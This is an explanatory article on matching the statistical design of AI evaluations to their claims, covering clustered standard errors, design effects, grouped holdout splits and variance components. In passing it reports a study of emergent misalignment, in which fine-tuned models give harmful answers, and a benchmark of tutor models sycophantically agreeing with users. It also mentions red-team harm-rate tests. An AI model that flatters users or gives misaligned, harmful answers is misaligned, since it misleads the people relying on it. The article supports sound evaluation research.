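# Matching the statistical design of an AI evaluation to its claim

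## What an evaluation claims, and what counts as one independent observation

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, scores the outputs and reports a summary, usually an average. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, buyers and regulators use benchmark scores to decide which systems to release, buy or permit, and most of those decisions concern cases that nobody tested. The statistical design of an evaluation is the plan for choosing what to observe so that the result supports conclusions about those untested cases.

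Suppose a language model answers 820 of 1,000 legal questions correctly when given the legal text needed to answer each one. People might take this 82% score to support any of six claims: that the model gets about 82% of these particular questions right, that it would get about 82% right on further questions of the same kind, that it would write good research memos for a law firm, that a rival developer's similar model would do about as well, that a second office of the firm would get the same results as the first, or that all of this will still be true next year. Evidence that is ample for one of these claims can be nearly worthless for another.

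### Terms

An item is one question or task in an evaluation, and a run is one attempt by a system at an item. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so repeated runs on the same item can give different answers. Items often form clusters, which are groups of items that share a source and so tend to have correlated scores. If a lawyer wrote 100 questions and a script produced ten versions of each by changing names, dates and sums, each original question is a template and its ten versions form a cluster. Questions about the same text passage, code repository or client file also form a cluster.

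A build is one fixed version of a system: the model weights (the numbers that training produces), the prompt, the tools, the retrieval index (the store of documents the system searches) and the settings. Changing any of these creates a different build. A lineage is a family of models linked by shared weights, training data or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A site is an organisation or office with its own cases, staff and review procedure.

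The target population is all the cases the claim is about. An inclusion rule defines it more precisely than a label like "legal tasks", which two people can use for quite different work. The rule is written down before anyone sees an output and decides which cases enter the sample, for instance every request about a termination clause that the office logged between January and June. A holdout is data that the evaluator uses only to test the claim, never for building, tuning or selection. In a chronological holdout, every case is dated after everything that went into the system. The independent unit is whatever the evaluator must sample anew to gain one more piece of evidence for the claim.

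### Standard error, and why one score needs two intervals

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the average of one sample and the average of the whole population. For a plain average of n independent scores, it equals their standard deviation, a measure of spread, divided by √n. Scores of 1 and 0 that average 0.82 have a standard deviation of √(0.82 × 0.18), or 0.384. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

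A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the sample average, here from 79.6% to 84.4%. If evaluators repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 questions and computed an interval from each, this method would produce intervals that contain the population's true average about 95% of the time. The formula assumes that the scores are independent. If the 1,000 questions came from 100 templates, the correct interval would probably be wider, by an amount that depends on how closely the scores within a template agree.

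Even with 1,000 unrelated questions, the interval just computed applies to only one of the six claims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

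How much the two intervals differ depends on how consistently a model answers each question, and real models fall between two extremes. At one extreme, a model always gives the same answer to the same question. If it gets 820 of the 1,000 questions right, it will get the same 820 right on every run, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 82%, with no sampling uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 2.4 points either way, because another draw of questions could have included more or fewer of the ones it gets wrong. At the other extreme, a model has an 82% chance of answering each question correctly. A second run on the same questions might give 81% or 83%, so a single run leaves this model's benchmark accuracy just as uncertain as its generalized accuracy.

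NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are valid. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but the table questions differed more from one another. With enough repeated runs and the same number of questions, the 83% on tables is therefore a more precise estimate of accuracy on the questions in the test, but a less precise estimate of accuracy on further questions like them. NIST also warns that two models may differ significantly in the first kind of accuracy (benchmark accuracy) but not in the second (generalized accuracy), which matters to anyone who picks a winner from a leaderboard.

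The definition depends on what counts as "similar". Benchmark builders usually write or collect their questions and seldom sample them at random from a larger list. The wider universe of questions is therefore an assumption, and the interval for generalized accuracy is only as credible as the argument for that assumption. Neither interval covers legal memos, other models, other offices or next year.

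### The unit follows the claim

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) states the general rule that "the independent unit follows the claim". The table applies this rule to the six claims above and to two closely related ones.

| Claim | Independent unit | What to hold out or sample | What more of the wrong unit gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets 82% of this list right | Run | Repeated runs of every item on the list | New items make a different list |
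| It would get about 82% of further questions of this kind | Item, or whole cluster where items share a source | Whole clusters absent from all tuning | More variants of the same templates: precision about those templates |
| The score survives a new type of alteration to the questions | Type of alteration | One whole type absent from all tuning | More examples of a familiar type: precision about that type |
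| The system does professional work well | Case from that work, or client file where cases share one | Outside tasks that enter by an inclusion rule, with scoring criteria prepared independently | More benchmark questions: precision about the benchmark |
| Another model would do as well | Build or lineage | A different build, or lineages that played no part in development | Twenty outputs from one build are not twenty systems |
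| Systems with higher scores make fewer errors at work | System or lineage | Several systems, each with a score and an error rate on the same cases | Hundreds of cases from one system: one score copied hundreds of times |
| The system works at another office | Site | The complete task and review procedure at other sites | More cases from the first office: precision about that office |
| The result will hold next year | Period | A chronological holdout as far ahead as the claim reaches | More cases from the same months: precision about those months |

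Collecting more data of the wrong kind is an easy mistake to make because the extra data are nearly always useful for something. A developer who runs one model 20 times on each of 1,000 items has 20,000 scores, and misapplying the plain formula to all of them gives a standard error of 0.27 points. But for a claim about other models, the sample size is still one, so the data contain no spread between systems from which to compute a standard error.

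The rule is old, and several fields arrived at it after making the same mistake. Reynolds's paper alone would be weak support for a new rule, because it is a single-author preprint from July 2026, Reynolds used language models to help draft it, and the results in its main worked example are constructed for illustration.

### Where the rule comes from

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark objected to a habit in experiments on language. A researcher might test whether people read one kind of word faster than another, using forty people and twenty words of each kind. The researcher would then run a significance test (a check on whether chance alone could easily produce the difference) that treated the people as a sample but not the words, and would claim that a result for those forty words held for the whole language. In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, an overview of his research,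 Clark calls the resulting statistical claims "often wildly exaggerated".

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated the competing tests and counted false alarms. In extreme cases, tests that treat only the people or only the words as a sample gave at least ten times as many false alarms as intended, which at the usual 5% level means at least half the time. The corrected tests became very conservative when the words varied little, and so would miss real effects.

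To build the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and made 50 variants from each. They reported that 25 models tended to do worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and computed the uncertainty by resampling the 100 templates instead of the 5,000 questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

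That leaves the drop unproven for the other 12, but does not show that it is absent, since 100 templates may be too few to reveal a small one. The fact that so many models moved the same way may mean something, but they all answered the same questions, so adding models does not make up for having too few templates. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals do, and a difference like this could lower many models' scores at once.

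*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) illustrates the problem with a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. The researcher sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at one metre and another eight at a single spot at ten. A significance test on the sixteen bags can validly show that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The experimental unit is the location, and the bags are more like repeated measurements of it.

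Hurlbert called the error pseudoreplication, which means testing for an effect against a measure of variation that is wrong for the hypothesis. In experiments like the one with the leaf bags, he traced it to sampling a smaller space than the hypothesis covers. The error appeared in 27% of 176 experimental studies published from 1960 on, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. R. A. Fisher and J. Wishart had made the point half a century earlier. One of Hurlbert's epigraphs is their 1930 remark that nobody would any longer dream of testing a treatment on just two plots.

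Schank disputes the charge in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, which argues that the worries about dependent samples and about scope both rest on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and independence. Hurlbert himself, twenty years after his first paper, pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments still permit a valid test. These objections have some merit. If spots at the same depth hardly differ, eight bags at one spot are enough. But the researcher needs other evidence that the spots hardly differ, because eight bags at one spot give no information about that. Likewise, an evaluator who has only one build needs other evidence about how much builds differ.

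The most general treatment comes from educational testing. In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Robert Brennan developed in a 2001 textbook, an observed score is a sample from a universe of observations that the investigator would have accepted in its place, such as those with different tasks or raters. The investigator declares which conditions, such as tasks and raters, may vary and which stay fixed. Reynolds cites an example of Brennan's in which two investigators start from the same variance figures but generalize to different universes. Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ in this way, because the questions are fixed in the first and sampled in the second.

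Researchers who study automated essay scoring have to make the same declaration. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its tasks and raters as samples from larger universes because its conclusions are meant to hold for tasks and raters outside the study. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) varies the model architecture but keeps the training data and the random seed (the number that sets off a program's random choices) fixed. Its results bear on other architectures within the same pipeline, but conclusions about other seeds would require a study that samples seeds.

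Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used this theory to measure the futility of adding the wrong unit. Many benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of other systems, and judges disagree about which systems are better. In the formula for error, that disagreement is divided by the number of judges and by nothing else, so extra items leave it untouched. On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, a single judge from Anand's panel of nine could never reach a reliability above 0.600, even with infinitely many items. (A reliability of 1 would mean that systems' average scores differ only because the systems do; 0.8 is the conventional threshold.)

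That ceiling depends on the design. It rose to 0.798 when Anand kept only the six current judges, and to 0.986 when judges compared answers in pairs instead of grading each on a scale. The algebra behind the ceiling is standard, but the figures come from another single-author preprint and may differ with other systems and judges.

The problem so far has been measuring the wrong thing precisely. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a deeper problem, his "new riddle of induction". Suppose every emerald examined before some date is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before that date and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds before that date doesn't favor either hypothesis.

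Reynolds applies the riddle to benchmarks. The 820 correct answers fit both the hypothesis that the model reasons well about law and the hypothesis that it answers well when given the relevant text. Correct answers to another 10,000 questions with the text supplied would also fit both. A few dozen requests that require the model to find the law itself might begin to distinguish between the two hypotheses.

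## How grouped data changes the uncertainty of a score

Suppose the 1,000 legal questions came from 40 client files, with 25 questions on each, and the claim is about other files of the same kind. Some files are harder than others. A model that misreads a badly drafted settlement will probably miss several of the 25 questions about it, and those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. The plain formula counts them as several, so it needs a correction. The size of the correction depends on how much of the variation in scores lies between files and on how many files there are.

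### Where the variance comes from

The variance of a set of scores is the square of their standard deviation. Variance is convenient here because the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, which is not true of standard deviations.

The score from one run can be modeled as the overall average plus three deviations. The file may be easier or harder than the average file, the question may be easier or harder than others about the same file, and the model may do better or worse on this run than it usually does on that question. V_cluster, V_item and V_run are the variances of these deviations, in that order.

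Now average over C clusters, with m items in each and K runs of each item. All the scores from one file share that file's deviation, so the average contains only C independent file deviations. It contains Cm question deviations and CmK run deviations. Averaging n independent deviations divides their variance by n, which gives:

variance of the average = V_cluster/C + V_item/(Cm) + V_run/(CmK)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. The formula assumes that the clusters are equal in size and drawn independently from the population the claim is about.

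If V_cluster = 0.03, V_item = 0.10 and V_run = 0.10, they total 0.23, which is the variance of right-or-wrong scores when a model gets about 64% right. A V_cluster of 0.03 means the model's true accuracy varies from file to file with a standard deviation of about 17 points. With 40 files, 25 questions per file and one run, the three variance terms are 0.00075, 0.0001 and 0.0001, so the standard error is 3.1 points. Treating all 1,000 rows as independent gives a standard error of √(0.23/1,000), or 1.5 points, and the resulting confidence interval is about half as wide as it should be.

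| Design | Scores collected | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 files, 25 questions each, 1 run | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 40 files, 25 questions each, 10 runs | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 40 files, 250 questions each, 1 run | 10,000 | 2.8 |
| 80 files, 25 questions each, 1 run | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 400 files, 25 questions each, 1 run | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 files, 1 question each, 1 run | 1,000 | 1.5 |

Running each question ten times instead of once requires ten times as many scores and reduces the standard error by 0.2 points. Doubling the number of files reduces it far more and requires only a fifth as many scores as the ten runs. Even with unlimited questions about each of the 40 files and unlimited runs, the V_cluster/C term would leave a standard error of 2.7 points.

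This floor applies only to claims about other files. If the firm's claim is about further questions on these same 40 files, differences between files no longer add sampling error, so V_cluster/C drops out and the original design has a standard error of 1.4 points.

### Design effect and effective sample size

The intra-cluster correlation, written rho, is the share of score variance that lies between clusters. In the example it is 0.03/0.23, or 0.13. With one run per item and a total variance of V, the clusters contribute rho × V/C to the variance of the average and everything else contributes (1 − rho) × V/(Cm). Adding these and taking out the naive variance V/(Cm) leaves a multiplier called the design effect:

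design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score. It equals the actual number of items divided by the design effect. With 25 items per cluster and a rho of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A set of 1,000 prompts then gives the same precision as about 294 independent prompts, and the correct interval is 1.84 times as wide as the naive one.

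Even a rho of 0.1 matters, because the formula multiplies it by nearly the cluster size, m. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches C/rho, so 40 clusters with a rho of 0.1 can never give more precision than 400 independent items.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a safety test with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a test can establish. If a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% at 299 prompts. This calculation requires approximately independent trials. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would be large enough if its prompts met that condition. If they were instead variations on a few themes, with a design effect of 3.4, they would count as roughly 153 independent prompts, and a model with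 a 1% harm rate would have about a one-in-five chance of showing no failures.

### Estimating the error from the scores

Evaluators seldom know these variances in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, took from the social sciences a formula that needs only the scores and a label that identifies each question's cluster:

SE_clustered = √[ SE_naive² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ]

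Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. When two questions about one passage both score above the average, or both below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the naive one. If the scores within each cluster are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

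Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Worth about this many independent questions |
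|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

RACE-H has little more than a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size is nearly three times as large. It has more passages and only three or four questions on each. Solving the design effect formula for rho gives roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. These values are approximate because the number of questions varies between passages. Another model could also give different values on the same benchmark.

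Repeated answers to one prompt need the same treatment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied models that give harmful answers to many kinds of questions after training on bad advice in a narrow field. In one experiment, a judge model rated 27.7% of 2,100 answers as misaligned. The answers came from only 83 clusters of prompts. Nadaf used the cluster as the unit of analysis and reported an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval from 25.8% to 29.6%. The wider interval is about what 174 independent answers would give.

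### How far repeated runs help

Miller also calculates how much repeated runs can reduce the variance of the average score in a simple case, where the questions are independent and the model's chance of getting each one right is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6, so running every question K times multiplies the variance of the average score by (1 + 2/K)/3 compared with a single run. Two runs cut it by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds however many runs are used, so the standard error can fall by at most 42%.

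Even that limit is generous, because the runs account for two-thirds of the variance in this example, compared with about a tenth in the example of the 40 client files. With repeated runs, the safe procedure is to average each question's runs first, then compute the standard error from those averages, clustering questions that share a source.

Miller advises against trying to remove the run variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model's chances of a correct answer are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run at the old temperature also had a total variance of 1/4, so the total has not fallen.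 Lowering the temperature has also changed the behaviour under test, and the evaluator can no longer reduce the error by averaging repeated runs.

Repeated runs help much more when comparing two models than when scoring one. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the difference between questions, but not the run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of variation across many pairs of models and found that run noise was usually the larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was around twice as large.

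Pairing the models' results by problem and averaging over runs can considerably reduce the gap needed for significance on a small benchmark. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and for two models near 50% accuracy, Wang calculates that the required gap falls from about 12 points, in an unpaired comparison with one run per problem, to between 2 and 4 points. If problems share a source, the evaluator still has to compute the standard error of the differences by cluster, and Miller gives a formula for this.

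### Projecting the error of other designs

Generalizability theory turns this reasoning into a two-step calculation. The investigator first runs a small study that crosses the conditions of interest, for instance by having every judge score every item under every prompt wording, and estimates a variance component for each condition and for their combinations. The investigator then puts those components into a formula like the one for the 40 files and changes the numbers of items, prompts or judges to calculate the error each design would have. The table of designs for the client files shows the second step with made-up components.

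*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied both steps to evaluations that use language models. In one of these, the safety benchmark AILuminate, a panel of three judges scored 141 responses from four systems. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. In the second step, Messing projected that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the one-prompt, one-judge design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

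MMLU is a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, so it has no judges. Its questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and according to the projection, the budget should go to new questions first. Running each question three times instead left an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget. It would be hard to guess both recommendations without a pilot study. The AILuminate figures rely on only three judges, a very small sample for estimating how much judges vary. The projected saving is therefore better evidence about where to spend than about exactly how much the spending will gain.

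In Messing's safety application and a second one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and judge were 53% to 70% too small. Leaving out such a component matters more as the evaluation grows, because each new item narrows the interval without reducing the error from the judge. In tests on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, naive 95% intervals contained the true value less often as items were added.

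Anand's ceiling on reliability follows from the same algebra. When the purpose is to compare systems, the error variance is:

V_system×item/n_items + V_system×judge/n_judges + V_system×item×judge/(n_items × n_judges) + V_run/(n_items × n_judges × n_runs)

V_system×judge measures how much particular judges favour particular systems, after allowing for how strict each judge is overall. It is the counterpart of V_cluster, and adding more items does not reduce it. With one judge, reliability cannot exceed V_system/(V_system + V_system×judge), where V_system is the true variance between systems.

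Adding items can make up for having fewer judges, but the number of items needed rises steeply near the highest reliability a single judge can reach. Using MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, Anand found that a reliability of 0.75 takes either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges with 30 items or one judge with 209. A single judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items, though three judges can.

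Cached responses can also spoil the first step. Anand sent each judging request several times to measure the run variance, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier responses and was returning copies. An investigator who missed this would have estimated a run variance of zero and concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

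### Resampling and mixed models

Many evaluators compute intervals with a bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw a new sample from their own data, with replacement, recompute the result, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method works for statistics that have no simple error formula, but resampling individual observations ignores any grouping in the data. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) tests video models on 27,000 trials, many of which share a video and therefore a scene, lighting and an actor. Resampling single trials gave an interval of plus or minus 0.53 points for one model, the same as the naive formula. Resampling whole videos accounted for the grouping and gave wider intervals, but the ordering of the types of model did not change.

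A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters, so it makes no assumption about how scores within a cluster are related. It does assume that the clusters are independent and that there are enough of them to represent the population.

The current data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, have a more elaborate structure, with 228 tasks in 79 families and repeated attempts at each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. METR resamples at three levels, drawing task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, resamples only the families.

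For a simple average, resampling at every level overestimates the uncertainty. The family averages already vary partly because each family has a limited number of tasks and attempts, so resampling tasks and attempts counts some of that noise twice. In the client-file example, resampling both files and the questions within them would add about 0.3 points to the standard error of 3.1. The overestimate may be different for a time horizon, which comes from a fitted curve, but a somewhat wide interval is still better than an interval computed from single attempts.

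In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that METR's basic curve fit corresponds to a model in which runs are independent. They call this assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the curves may still be right. Dependence between runs affects the accuracy of the interval around an estimate more than the accuracy of the estimate itself. METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that a few big families do not dominate the fit. Nguyen and Fithian go further and include the grouping in the statistical model. Each task has its own difficulty, tasks in a family share part of that difficulty, and repeated runs by one system on one task are correlated.

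A mixed model is a regression that treats some of its effects, such as the difficulty of a question, as random draws from a common distribution. In the NIST report, Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. When they estimated accuracy on further questions of the same kind, the simple average gave valid but wide intervals. Repeated runs narrowed the intervals, and the mixed models narrowed them further.

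The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, which may also reveal problems with the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulties Keller and colleagues estimated were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. Either models and people find different questions hard, or some of the labels are wrong.

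A mixed model accounts for passages or templates only if the analyst includes a term for them. All these methods measure only sampling error. If an AI model saw the test material during training, its score is too high, and a wider interval does not correct that.

### When there are few clusters

Corrections for clustering become unreliable when there are few clusters. In *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy and 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions each, then counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. (Under the central limit theorem, or CLT, averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the 1.96 in a 95% interval relies on this.) With few clusters, the intervals from Miller's formula were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with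 a term for clusters produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as intended for every number of clusters. Such a model starts from a distribution of plausible accuracies and updates it using the scores.

When clusters are equal in size, Miller's formula depends only on the spread of the cluster averages, and on average it understates the variance by a fraction 1/C, where C is the number of clusters. That is 2.5% with 40 clusters, about 17% with six, and 50% with two. The cluster bootstrap has the same bias. A few cluster averages also give an imprecise estimate of the variance, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is too small. Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.57 for six clusters and 2.02 for 40. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula and the bootstrap both give an interval of zero width.

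The simulation favours the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model that the method assumes. However, they also tried mismatched starting distributions, and the method's coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the CLT intervals. The simulation also exaggerates the problem because its clusters were very tight, with an average rho of about 0.6, which is higher than the rough values for any of Miller's three benchmarks. Looser clusters would make the failures milder, but a spread estimated from two or six clusters would still be unreliable.

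*Within-task hazards of AI agents* uses METR data with between 63 and 79 task families for each model in the newer data, and between five and 49 in the older release. An interval computed by resampling five families is based on only five independent pieces of information, even if those families contain hundreds of attempts.

### How many items to take from each cluster

More clusters are always better for the same number of items, but clusters can be expensive. Preparing a client file may mean obtaining permission, removing names and having a lawyer read the whole matter, after which each further question costs little. Suppose a new cluster costs c_cluster and each item in it costs c_item. A budget B then pays for C = B/(c_cluster + m × c_item) clusters. Substituting this into the variance formula and finding the value of m that makes the variance smallest gives a standard rule of survey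 sampling:

m* = √[ (c_cluster/c_item) × (1 − rho)/rho ]

If a file costs as much as 20 questions and rho is 0.1, then m* = √(20 × 9), or about 13 questions per file. The table compares some alternatives with the same budget as the original design of 40 files with 25 questions each, which costs as much as 1,800 questions.

| Questions per file | Files | Questions in all | Design effect | Effective sample size |
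|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 1.0 | 85 |
| 5 | 72 | 360 | 1.4 | 257 |
| 13 | 54 | 702 | 2.2 | 319 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 10.9 | 138 |

Anywhere from about 10 to 25 questions per file works nearly as well as the optimum, so a rough estimate of rho is good enough. A large error in the estimate would still matter. If rho were 0.5, as on DROP, the best number would be four or five questions per file, and most of the original 25 would be wasted.

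The rule does not account for how many clusters a reliable interval needs. A budget equal to the cost of 200 questions covers only six files at 13 questions per file. An evaluator would do better to take fewer questions from more files, even if this somewhat reduces nominal precision, because six files give too uncertain an estimate of the spread between files to support a reliable interval.

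## Holding out whole groups of items and whole types of alteration

Correcting for clusters widens an interval but leaves it centred on the same score. This correction is enough unless someone has adjusted the system on related questions, in which case the score itself is probably too high.

Suppose the firm has 1,000 legal questions, ten from each of 100 templates, and its engineers tune a prompt on 800 questions picked at random. With the tuned prompt, the model gets 90% right on templates the engineers have worked with and would get 84% right on new ones. The other 200 questions come from the same templates, so testing on them gives a score near 90%. Computing the standard error by template widens the interval around that score, and writing more versions of the same templates narrows it again, but neither moves the score towards 84%. To estimate accuracy on new templates, the firm needs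 to test on questions from templates the engineers never worked with.

The same thing happens with a fine-tuned model (one with extra training for a task), a classifier that flags errors, or a grading rubric that evaluators revised after reading outputs. It can happen with the choice of items too, if the evaluator dropped some questions after seeing how models did on them. An evaluator who writes new questions, runs a frozen model on them and changes nothing afterwards needs only the clustered standard error. (The developer may still have trained the model on similar material, a separate problem that publication dates help to detect.)

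*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) held out whole families of prompts while refining its rubric. Its benchmark tests whether language-model tutors agree with users when they shouldn't, using 360 families of trick prompts with nine variants each. In each of six domains, 18 families were used for calibration and for refining the rubric, and the headline results come from the other 42.

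### Building a grouped split

1. Write down what makes two items siblings: a shared template, passage, client file, code repository or author, or wording more alike than a stated threshold.
2. Link every pair of items that meets any one of these conditions.
3. Treat all items that a chain of links connects as one group.
4. Assign whole groups at random to development or test. If both sides need every type of item, do this separately within each type.
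5. Check that no link crosses from one side to the other, and store a record of the assignment that nobody can quietly change.
6. Do all the tuning on the development groups, freeze the system, run the test once and compute the standard error by group.

Twelve questions are enough to show how this differs from a random split.

| Group | Questions | Links |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 and 3 share a template; 3 and 4 share a client file; 4 and 5 share another template |
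| B | 6, 7, 8 | One template |
| C | 9, 10 | One template |
| D | 11, 12 | One client file |

Questions 1 and 5 share nothing directly, but a chain of links joins them, so they belong to the same group. A random split into eight development questions and four test questions might put 2, 5, 7 and 12 in the test, each of which has a sibling in development. Across all possible random splits, an average of 3.6 of the four test questions have a sibling in development. Putting groups C and D in the test also gives an eight-to-four split, but no test question then has a sibling in development. In the 1,000-question example, a random split has less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a given test question without a sibling in development.

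Most of the difficulty is in the first step. GSM-Symbolic, the set of mathematics templates described earlier, also has harder versions called P1 and P2, and all three levels come from the same 100 original questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used part of this set as a pilot and kept the rest as a holdout. At first it split the templates separately within each level. No template was in both the pilot and the holdout, but between 28 and 37 of the pilot's original questions (it had roughly 35) also appeared in the holdout at another level. When a second analysis split by original question, one of the paper's corrections for clustering looked less successful. Leakage may not explain all of that change, because the new pilot also had fewer distinct questions, only 15.

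Near-duplicates are harder to catch than shared labels. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), on software that sorts purchases into categories, grouped identical items but still had near-duplicates and shared brand names on both sides of the split. Automatic clustering may not solve this. *Refnd* (2026), which works with short proteins, found that a common clustering tool does not fully enforce the similarity threshold the user sets. The fifth step therefore checks the finished split.

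A rule can also be too broad. If sharing a statute counted as a link, most of the firm's questions might end up in one group, and no split would be possible. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) compared several ways of grouping concepts and found that some left many concepts ungrouped, while one produced overly broad groups. The evaluator has to decide which kinds of similarity the system could exploit and which kinds the target cases will also have.

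### How much random splits overstate

The classic measurements come from text-to-SQL, the task of translating English questions into SQL database queries. Many questions lead to queries that differ only in names and numbers. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, compared the usual split, which assigns questions individually, with a "query split". For the query split, they replaced names and numbers with variables, treated queries that then matched as one, and kept all the questions for each query on the same side of the split.

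The table gives accuracy in percent for two systems. The neural model can build new queries and copy words from the question. The template system can only pick a query pattern from its training data and fill in the blanks, so it cannot answer a question that needs a new pattern.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Neural model, question split | Neural model, query split | Template system, question split | Template system, query split |
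|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 70 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100 | 4 | 95 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 51 | 32 | 46 | 0 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 59 | 5 | 52 | 0 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 71 | 20 | 57 | 0 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 81 | 74 | 0 | 0 |

On Advising, a system that could not generalize to new queries scored 80% under the usual split and beat the neural model. The neural model's accuracy fell sharply on the query split, and its errors there help to explain why. In 675 of 705 cases, it reproduced a known query pattern that was wrong for the question.

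The gap is small on Academic because nearly every question there has its own query, which makes the two splits almost the same. But reducing redundancy in other datasets did not make new queries easier. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues cut four of them down to one question per query, accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell.

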